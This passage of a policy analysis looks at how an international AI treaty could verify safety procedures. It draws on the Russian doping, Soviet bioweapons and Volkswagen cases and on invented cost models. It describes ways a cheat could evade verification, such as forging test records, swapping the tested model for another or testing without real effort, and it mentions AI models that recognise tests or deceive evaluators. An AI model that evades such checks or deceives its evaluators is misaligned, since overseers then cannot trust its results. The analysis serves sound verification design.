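The ruling punished only the false data, because the rules it relied on took effect in April 2018 and couldn't apply to the earlier scheme (WADA 2021). The main penalty for Sochi had come from the IOC, which in December 2017 suspended the Russian Olympic Committee, fined it $15 million and required Russians at the 2018 Winter Games to compete as neutrals.

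The decision rule does not easily explain why anyone altered the data. Russia knew that WADA held an earlier copy, and WADA had warned that it would treat false data as the most serious kind of breach. The officials responsible may have overestimated their skill, or thought that an honest handover would be worse for Russia than getting caught. Either way, the case shows that a high chance of detection doesn't always deter a state.

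### The Soviet germ weapons that nobody inspected

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons and came into force in 1975. The convention has no inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines. Scientists there and in military laboratories developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Estimates of the programme's staff range from about 30,000 for Biopreparat alone to about 60,000 in total.

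In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Other countries had no right to inspect the laboratory, so they could not settle the matter.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme about ten times larger than Western governments had thought. The British and American governments raised this privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in early 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and denied everything. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. Later that year Ken Alibek, who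 had been Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States and described its products and organisation in detail.

The programme had run for more than 14 years under a treaty that banned it. Nobody punished the Soviet Union or Russia for it, and Western governments later paid some of its institutes to give their scientists peaceful work.

### How often insiders talked

The invented example sets p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret, at 0.1% a year. The Russian and Soviet cases allow a rough check on that figure. The Russian scheme ran for about three years before the German broadcast. If 1,000 people knew about it and the Stepanovs count as one leak, there was one leak in 3,000 person-years, or 0.03% a year. Counting only the 246 athletes who might have taken part knowingly gives 0.14%. Including officials and laboratory staff would lower both figures.

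The Soviet programme gives a far lower figure. If 60,000 people kept the secret for 14.5 years until Pasechnik left, p was about 0.0001%, which is below Grimes's lowest estimate. Most of those workers probably didn't know what their work was for, but even if only 5,000 did, p was about 0.0014%, at least 20 times lower than in Russia.

One likely reason is that Russian athletes and officials travelled and could talk to foreign journalists, while Soviet weapons scientists lived under much tighter control. A state that wanted to hide AI work could choose how tightly to control its staff. Even so, using the Soviet p for the state with 30 vetted people lowers its overall chance of detection only from 20% to 18%, because insiders were already unlikely to expose it.

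A more important guess is the 15% chance that foreign intelligence or journalists find the breach without any inspections. Western governments underestimated the Soviet programme about tenfold, and American planners missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. Suppose the true figure for a well-hidden breach is 5%. The state's chance of being caught then falls to 11%, and its total expected loss from cheating falls from 3.4 months to 2.3. Even if it loses two months to secrecy, as in the version of the example where it decided to comply, the total is only 3.3 months. It gains four months by cheating, so it cheats.

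### The cases side by side

| Case | What outsiders checked | People involved | Time undetected | What exposed it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, doping | Samples and laboratory results | Over 1,000 athletes, plus officials | About 3 years | Whistleblowers, then forensic work | $15 million fine; Olympic suspension; later, two years without its flag |
| Soviet Union, germ weapons | Nothing | 30,000 to 60,000 | Over 14 years | Defectors | None |
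| Iraq, nuclear | Declared reactor fuel | Thousands | Most of the 1980s | A lost war, a defector and searches | Forced disarmament |
| North Korea, nuclear | Declared plutonium and waste | Unknown | About 2 months from the start of inspections | Laboratory analysis of samples | Loss of some technical aid, then an offer of new reactors |
| Volkswagen, emissions | Cars in a laboratory | Unknown | About 7 years | Road tests by outside researchers | Over €30 billion in total costs |

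Like the three secrets that Grimes studied, the cases in this table all came to light, so they don't show that cheats always get caught.

The missing cases also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose many states start secret programmes in the same year, and each programme has a 10% chance of exposure every year. Within five years, about 41% of them will have been exposed, after an average of 2.8 years. A historian who studied only those would think that secrets last less than three years on average, when the true average is ten.

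The list of cheats also leaves out any governments that considered cheating, decided it was too risky and left no trace of having thought about it. Those would be the cases where checks worked best. We can't use the five cases to estimate what share of cheats get caught or how many states the checks deterred. They are better evidence of what a determined state can do.

The cases also all involve large violations. If a laboratory quietly skipped one required step, a defector's account of it would not be newsworthy.

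### Whether a state can afford to cheat

A determined state can easily afford the financial cost of cheating. In the invented example, forging paper records costs about $0.4 million in pay. Even the most expensive hidden site would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in three and a half months at its early 2026 rate. Iraq, far poorer than the United States or China, spent up to $10 billion on its secret nuclear programme.

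Lost time is harder for a state to make up. If the chance of detection is 20% and discovery would set the state back twelve months, secrecy has to delay it by more than 1.6 months to deter it from hiding a result worth four months. At an 11% chance of detection, the delay has to exceed 2.7 months. The Russian case suggests that hiding test results causes less delay than that. The FSB needed about five months to find a way into the bottles, but athletes went on competing and doping in the meantime. A hidden training programme is different, because a site with a fraction of the chips falls further behind every month, however rich the government is.

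A state may also lack specialists it can trust. The most damaging leaks in the Russian and Soviet cases came from Rodchenkov, Pasechnik and Alibek, who had all held senior positions. The governments could have done without any one junior worker, but they needed people like these, who knew enough to be believed and had contacts abroad. A state that confined an AI secret to 30 people would have to include some of its best researchers, and vetting wouldn't make them easy to replace. A country with thousands of such researchers can pick the most loyal, which a country with only a few dozen can't do.

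Secrecy also isolates a team. People at a hidden site can read what others publish, but they can't publish, discuss their problems at conferences or recruit openly. If isolation slowed a team by a fifth, the team would lose 1.6 months in eight. That loss would deter the state in the main example if the team was doing the developer's most important work. Isolation would hardly matter for a few people concealing one test result.

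The loss of trust lasts longest. In November 2026, more than twelve years after Sochi, RUSADA was still in breach of WADA's rules, and WADA's president said his trust in it was "very limited", according to Cyprus Mail's *Trust in Russian anti-doping system remains ‘very limited’, WADA chief says* (2026). WADA can't clear RUSADA without an audit in Moscow, which the war in Ukraine has made too dangerous. Russia still has no approved laboratory, so laboratories abroad analyse its athletes' samples, as Sportnet's *Antidopingová agentúra sľubuje ostražitosť pri kontrole Rusov* reported. If a state lost trust in this way over AI, its partners might refuse for a decade to believe its safety tests.

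But other institutions may forgive a cheat sooner. The IOC provisionally lifted its suspension of Russia in July 2026, which opens the way for Russians to compete fully at the 2028 Olympics, according to NPR's *The IOC clears the way for Russian athletes to return* (2026). That suspension concerned sports bodies in occupied parts of Ukraine, not doping, so the decision is weak evidence of whether sports officials had come to trust Russian drug tests. But it shows that governments can't count on exclusion lasting, whatever the offence.

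### What a state controls that a company doesn't

Volkswagen could stall its regulators, but Russia could also use a criminal investigation to keep inspectors out. Its Investigative Committee, a police agency that answers to the president, opened a case over the doping allegations, sealed the samples stored at the Moscow laboratory as evidence and kept WADA out. The laboratory's data were altered while the committee controlled the site, and the case, supposedly opened to investigate the cheating, helped to conceal it.

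Russia also brought criminal proceedings against the witness, Rodchenkov. One of the technical experts who later defended the data had worked for the investigators on that case. A company can sue a former employee or damage her reputation, but it can't prosecute her.

Courts also treat companies and states very differently. American prosecutors could charge Volkswagen, and regulators could refuse to approve its new models, but no court could compel the Russian officials who ordered the alterations. The sports court could punish only RUSADA, which had signed the anti-doping rules, and the officials and athletes who wanted to attend international events. Under an AI treaty, a verifier might similarly have a clear legal case against a developer that had only followed its government's orders.

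But a government's control over records ends at its border. Russia couldn't retrieve the copy of the database the whistleblower had given WADA, or alter the bottles already in foreign laboratories. North Korea had the same problem once the IAEA had taken samples of its plutonium out of the country.

### The sceptical and hopeful readings

A sceptic can point out that Russia defeated an established anti-doping system with sealed samples, international standards and regular audits, and found a way around each new check within months. An AI verifier would start with a much less developed system. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, although a few years of serious effort might change that.

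The penalties also support the sceptic. David Sharpe, who then headed Australia's anti-doping agency, said that hundreds of individual athletes had received heavier sanctions than Russia, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *WADA v RUSADA*. Volkswagen, the only company in the table, paid by far the most. If discovery harms a state as little as it harmed Russia, even a detection probability near 100% might not deter it.

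A hopeful reader can answer that the checks made cheating much more complicated. Without sealed bottles, the laboratory could have cheated just by falsifying a database. Because the bottles were sealed, Russia had to bring in its security service, build a store of clean urine and work through the night during the Olympics. Each of these steps needed more people, and some left physical traces that investigators could find years later. Russia's centralised scheme lasted about three years before insiders exposed it, while the unchecked Soviet programme lasted more than fourteen.

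This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union was also a far more closed society, and whistleblowers, not routine tests, exposed Russia's doping. But the stored test samples made it possible to check the whistleblowers' claims. After the Sverdlovsk deaths, the Soviet Union's accusers had no sealed sample to open, and the argument over whether infected meat was the cause went on for more than a decade. Rodchenkov's claims could have remained in dispute too if McLaren had had no bottles to examine.

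Harack and colleagues recommend combining imperfect checks so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Something like this happened by accident in the Russian case. Each piece of evidence was weak on its own. The laboratory records looked clean, Rodchenkov was a confessed cheat with a grudge, and the scratched caps would have proved little about who scratched them.

The hopeful reading is persuasive about the value of a check that leaves lasting evidence, but it doesn't carry over easily to unproven procedures, because drug tests work. Russia went to such trouble because an honest laboratory would have found steroids in its athletes' urine. An AI test that can reveal a dangerous capability would give a state a similar reason to cheat and a similar need for accomplices. If a required procedure can't reveal anything a state wants to hide, the state can carry it out honestly while inspectors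 watch, without having to conceal anything.

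## Choosing checks that cost a cheat more than an honest party

A check that costs a cheat a month is a bad bargain if it also costs every honest developer a month. One way to compare checks is to divide what each adds to a cheat's expected loss by what it costs a developer that keeps the agreement:

cost ratio = rise in (C + P × L) ÷ H

H is the honest developer's total loss from a check, converted into months. It includes money, delay and exposed secrets. Money is usually the smallest part, because a large developer spends thousands of times more on computing than on an outside audit.

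Signed checklists can do badly on this test. If five people spend a year filling them in honestly, the invented developer loses 0.2 months. A cheat who has five people forge them in a month loses 0.02 months, and if the verifier can't recognise the forgeries, P doesn't rise. The ratio is 0.1, so the honest developer loses ten times as much as the cheat.

Sampling test records in the weeks before each release does much better. For the invented company, it raised the expected loss from 3.1 months to 6.4. An honest developer might lose about 0.25 months, made up of 0.02 months of staff time answering requests and a week waiting for the verifier. That gives a ratio of 13. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the records reveal a method that saves a rival two months, the honest developer loses another 0.2 months on average, and the ratio falls to 7. If 5% of honest developers also set off a false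 alarm, and other states treat every alarm as proof, H rises by another 0.6 months and the ratio falls to 3.

The ratio helps to rank checks, but whether a cheat gives up depends only on the total. A check that barely burdens honest developers has a very good ratio even if it adds just 0.1 months to the cheat's loss. A verifier would therefore add checks in order of ratio, best first, until C + P × L exceeds G. The ranking can mislead when one check is useless without another.

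### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Exposed secrets are the hardest part of H to estimate, and they may explain why so few arms control agreements exist. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that any deal needs monitoring that reveals enough to make cheating risky but does not give the monitoring side too large a military advantage. An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

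In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ T

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt, S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and T is the expected gain from cheating. A successful attempt becomes obvious, so the bracketed term is the chance that the other side learns of the cheating, either by detecting the attempt or by seeing it succeed.

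In an invented example, λ is 10%, τ is 20%, S is 10 and T is 4. The left side is 2.8, so the state cheats. If inspectors raise τ to 60%, the left side rises to 6.4 and the deal holds. But inspectors also learn things that would reduce their own side's losses in a conflict. Avoiding the conflict then saves less, and if S falls to 6, the left side is 3.84 and the deal fails again. The model also assumes that an honest state never sets off an alarm. False alarms would make agreement even harder.

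Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to watch Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count by spying. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

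The Iraqi case complicates the idea that refusing inspection should count as a breach. An honest state may refuse because it fears what else the inspectors will learn. A refusal is better evidence of cheating if the agreement has already limited the inspectors to a few narrow questions.

How much checking rivals accept also depends on their domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to accept light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take the calculated risk of agreeing to intensive checks.

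A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that AI sharpens the trade-off. It begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

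Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall between the two. They are conspicuous, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. A verifier checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

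AI also helps the verifier draw conclusions from fragments of data. Routine compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite pictures, hiring records and electricity use. A rival can also store today's reports and analyse them later with better systems. The article proposes "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can separate the compliance answer from everything else and confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that whether this is possible against a powerful state is still conjecture.

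Testing a model's answers reveals less information than monitoring all its chips, which gives a procedure clause some advantage. But answers about bioweapons may themselves be dangerous, and training records can contain a developer's best ideas.

### What a developer can prove while revealing little

Some checks can return only a yes or no. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes doing this with protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, so the verifier sees nothing else. Both sides can examine the code line by line to make sure it keeps and sends nothing extra, whereas human inspectors remember whatever they see.

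OpenMined (a nonprofit), the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each party kept its own data secret. The verifier also needs secrecy, because its questions may contain dangerous knowledge and a developer that knows them in advance can train its model to pass.

Harack thinks that existing protected hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he would re-run the work in a data centre that both sides trust, as would Scher and Thiergart.

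This method suits precise claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three examples: certain chips only run models and don't train them, the model in use passed certain tests, and training follows agreed code and data. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm with a commercial interest in such checks, is building a pilot system that re-runs recorded work on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

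Harack suggests that developers could use the method's yes-or-no answers to show that their models won't lie to customers or regulators in their written reasoning. Protected hardware can prove that a particular test for lying ran and that the model passed it. It can't prove that the test detects lying, so it doesn't validate an unproven procedure. No agreed piece of code can yet confirm that a red team tried its best.

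Even narrow answers can leak information through their timing. A developer that sends a commitment whenever it saves a new model version tells its rival when training starts and stops. It could hide this by sending one commitment at the same hour every day, even if nothing has changed.

### Which procedure to require

Negotiators choosing among unproven procedures have to compare how well each one's records reveal cheating and how likely each is to reduce the danger. If the records of two procedures reveal cheating equally well, negotiators should choose the one more likely to reduce the danger. For example, a verifier might be able to re-run two kinds of safety training equally well, while experts give one a 20% chance of working and the other 5%. A cheat would have to do the same work to falsify either, but the first would give honest developers four times the chance of a benefit.

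Choosing a check is harder when the more promising safety procedure leaves worse records. Skilled red-teamers may find dangers that a fixed list of questions misses, but a verifier can't re-run a search that depends on their ingenuity. A clause could require both, using the fixed test for inspection and requiring only a modest amount of red-teaming. If negotiators chose procedures by their records alone, they would push developers to spend their safety budgets on whatever is easiest to log.

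States may also disagree about the odds, since each will tend to give high odds to the procedure that slows it least. Independent experts could publish their estimates before bargaining starts, though they would have little evidence to go on.

### Records, samples and interviews

Making records permanent as the work happens delays an honest developer very little. Having one engineer maintain the system all year would delay the invented developer by 0.04 months. A cheat loses the chance to change its account later, which is a much greater loss. The system also makes innocent mistakes permanent, so the agreement should let developers add a dated correction while keeping the original.

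If the verifier chooses which records to see, a hostile one could ask for those most useful to its own laboratories. Selecting records at random after the developer has committed to them removes most of this risk. The verifier still needs to choose a few records itself to follow up tips, but the agreement can limit how many.

Scher and colleagues take this approach to inspections of suspected sites, which their draft treaty limits to 20 a year in any one country. The country must grant access within 24 hours, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. A developer could delete files in that time, but if it had already committed to them, it couldn't explain why they were missing.

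However, each inspection needs the unanimous approval of a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft also lets the two countries run their own verification efforts, but neither could use these to force open a locked building.

Of these checks, only private staff interviews are likely to reveal that a team did poor work on purpose. An inspector can ask a tester whether she had enough time, whether anyone discouraged her from looking further, and whether she would have expected to find a danger if one existed. If all 300 skilled staff spent half a day on interviews every three months, the developer would lose about 0.1 months a year.

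Interviewing engineers could expose secrets, since an engineer knows far more than any test result contains. Staff could rehearse answers to a short agreed list of questions, so the inspector could draw a few at random from a longer list that both sides have approved.

### Linking the tested model to the one in use

Sampling achieves nothing if a cheat can test one model and use another, so the verifier also needs to check the model's identity.

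The commitment to the weights places almost no burden on an honest developer, but having to get approval for each change to its products could be a heavy one. If every new instruction or tool needed approval, a company that updated its software each week might spend more time waiting than working.

The draft treaty has a rule for training that could be adapted to this problem. Officials approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports each change when making it. Deciding which changes are small is difficult. Giving a model internet access may take one line of code and make the model much more dangerous, so a list of permitted changes should leave out new tools.

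### Making falsification a breach

An agreement on unproven procedures needs to define a breach that the verifier can establish without showing that anyone was in danger. The whistleblower article in Scher and colleagues' draft protects people who report violations, including "falsification of declarations", evasion of verification, concealed chips and undeclared data centres. The draft has no separate article on falsification, but a treaty about procedures could include one.

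A clause might read, "Submitting a false record required by this agreement, and failing to correct it within ten days of a query, is a breach, whether or not the procedure concerned reduces any risk." The last part stops a cheat from defending itself by arguing that the procedure was useless. The ten days give honest developers time to correct the wrong logs that their staff and AI systems sometimes produce.

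This wording leaves out intent because, if the verifier had to prove that a government knew a record was false, the government could blame a laboratory or a software fault. Scher and colleagues avoid a similar problem by presuming that unauthorised AI development above their limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The equivalent for falsified records is to hold a state responsible for every required record from its territory. Governments may object to answering for a company's lies, but otherwise a state could order a company to lie and then blame it.

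A correction period could also help a cheat, who could submit forgeries and correct only those that the verifier queried. To limit this, the agreement could allow corrections for only a small number of records a year, and none for the results that decide whether a developer may release a model.

Falsifying a result must also leave a developer worse off than reporting it. In the example, an honest report of a dangerous capability holds the model back for four months. If developers that report promptly waited only three, G would fall to three, and the detection probability needed to deter a company that loses one month to concealment would drop from 25% to 17%. The shorter wait would weaken the limit a little, since the developer would have less time to fix the danger.

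### Agreeing the response and the end date

Iklé's question of what to do after detecting a violation is easier to answer before anyone has cheated. Scher and colleagues' draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the draft's council then finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

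The council's unanimity rule is a problem here too, because the accused may have a vote. One remedy is to make the early steps automatic. For example, a developer that fails to explain a missing test record within five days could have to keep the model off the market until it does. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a five-day hold would delay it by about 0.01 months on average, while a cheat would face an open-ended hold. Automatic sanctions or hardware seizures would deter more, but governments are unlikely to give up control over decisions that serious.

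The agreement also needs a way to drop procedures that turn out to be useless, because continuing them wastes honest developers' time. But it is hard to prove that a procedure is useless, and a state may call one useless because it finds the checks inconvenient.

The default matters most when decisions must be unanimous. Either state can end a procedure that lapses unless both renew it, while either can keep a useless one in force if dropping it requires both to agree. A compromise would be a fixed end date, with one automatic extension for any procedure that independent reviewers still think has a reasonable chance of working.

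Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, and their technical body could update methods in between. Three years looks slow for reviewing procedures, because monitoring of written reasoning became much less reliable from one OpenAI model to the next. A replacement procedure should start before the old one ends, or a cheat could use the gap.

### Arrangements in late 2026

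Nobody designed the arrangements of late 2026 to verify a treaty, but they show how far existing practice was from one.

| Arrangement | What a cheat would have to falsify | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside developers | The daily work that the evaluator sees, or the place where the real work happens | The evaluator, and staff who talk to it |
| White House accord | Reports to its own oversight team, an auditor and a board committee | Any of those three, if they look |
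| Audit law, such as Illinois's | The records that the auditor examines | The auditor, and staff who prepared the records |
| Chinese filing and inspection | The filing, and any training data or algorithms that officials inspect | Chinese regulators |

Evaluators working inside developers would do most to expose a company that cheats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving an independent evaluator ongoing, employee-level access while a developer trains its models, with checkpoints when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst quoted by The Indian Express, stressed that this was a proposal, not US regulation. An evaluator inside the company could see that a team had only a week for its tests, which would not appear as a breach in any log.

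How much a check burdens a cheat relative to an honest party depends on who employs the evaluator. A developer can easily afford a few salaries, and a domestic evaluator bound by confidentiality exposes few secrets to rivals. A Chinese evaluator with employee-level access to an American laboratory would expose almost everything. Scher and colleagues' draft includes auditors from the United States and China inside selected high-risk organisations, but under a treaty that has stopped the race to superintelligence. A procedure clause would more plausibly rely on domestic evaluators who send commitments to a foreign verifier. That would help against a dishonest company but would do very little against a state that controls the evaluator.

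The White House accord of 29 September is weaker. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page text. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to have an internal team check the controls, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and to give a board committee oversight, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

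The board committee is the accord's most useful deterrent. Because auditors report to it directly, a manager hiding a result has to mislead the directors or get them to help hide it. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. A company could avoid scrutiny by choosing a lenient auditor and a narrow set of questions, without falsifying any records. With no agreed penalty, L consists only of embarrassment and lost customers.

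The accord could become stronger, as its signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a new federal task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. The law firm contrasted the accord, which the president called "self-policing", with his June order for voluntary government scrutiny of models before release.

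An audit law, such as Illinois's, legally requires an outside check, so a company that deceives its auditor risks more than bad publicity. How much harder the audit makes cheating depends on whether the auditor picks its own samples or reads what the company supplies. Such a law is a poor check on governments, because a US state has no authority over a Chinese laboratory and its auditors would probably have no access to a secret federal project.

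China has binding rules, but they apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Zhao explained that some of these companies must pass security assessments and file with the authorities before launch, and that regulators can inspect their training data, labelling and algorithms. A company that skipped required work would have to deceive officials with legal powers over it, who are in a stronger position than an American auditor is under the accord. China's newest safety framework also mentions models that deceive evaluators or escape test environments, and asks developers to validate safety during training, but it is only guidance.

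These rules would hardly restrain a cheating state, because the officials who might notice the cheating work for that state. A model kept for internal or military use may never need a filing, and Zhao said that releasing a model's weights for download might not clearly count as offering a public service. A treaty could still use the filing system by having each developer send the verifier a cryptographic commitment to its filing on the day it files. The commitment would not reveal the filing's contents, but if the verifier later had reason to demand the filing, it could check that neither the company nor the regulator had changed it.

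### Which choices change the invented developer's decision

The invented company has found a dangerous capability and would gain four months by hiding it. The full package consists of records locked as work happens, random samples before each release, private interviews, a link between the tested model and the released one, a rule that falsification is a breach, and an agreed response that delays a cheat by twelve months. Removing one part at a time shows how much each contributes.

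Some inputs are new guesses. Over the four months, interviews raise the chance of a leak that others believe from 3% to 9% for the company and from 0.3% to 1% for the state with 30 vetted people. Fixed records double the chance that the verifier recognises a forgery, so a sample exposes the company 55% of the time and the state 8% of the time. If falsification isn't a breach, only one discovery in three leads to the penalty. If states haven't agreed on a response, L is three months instead of twelve.

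| Checks in force | Company's expected loss | State's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole package | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| No private interviews | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| No records fixed as work happens | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Yearly samples that miss the breach | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Falsification not a breach | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| No link between tested and released model | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| No agreed response | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Whole package, plus a re-run of the decisive test | 10.9 | 8.3 |

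The company complies whenever its expected loss exceeds four months. This result requires four of the choices: the timing of the samples, the falsification clause, the link and the agreed response. Two of these are only treaty wording, so they need no inspectors and expose no secrets, but they are useless unless the other checks detect something.

The state cheats under the whole package, though only just. It changes its decision when the verifier runs the decisive test itself on the model in use. In the last row, this has a 50% chance of exposing the hidden result, since the model might recognise the test or the questions might miss the danger. The state's forgeries don't change how the model answers, however good they are. The re-run depends on the link, because otherwise the state would offer a different model. Even with both checks, the state could move the dangerous model to a hidden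 site, and the verifier would then have to rely on counting chips.

An honest developer loses about 0.6 months a year to the package: 0.2 to staff time, a week to waiting, and 0.2 to the risk of exposed secrets. Compared with no checks, the package raises the company's expected loss from cheating by 6.5 months, about 11 times the honest developer's loss. For the state, the ratio is about 2 without the re-run and 10 with it.

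Of the checks considered here, only a private interview with the testers, or an evaluator working beside them, has much chance of exposing a developer that tests without real effort. Such a developer has no result to hide, and re-running its weak test would give the same reassuring answer. Private interviews look almost worthless in the table because the table covers only the case of a hidden result.
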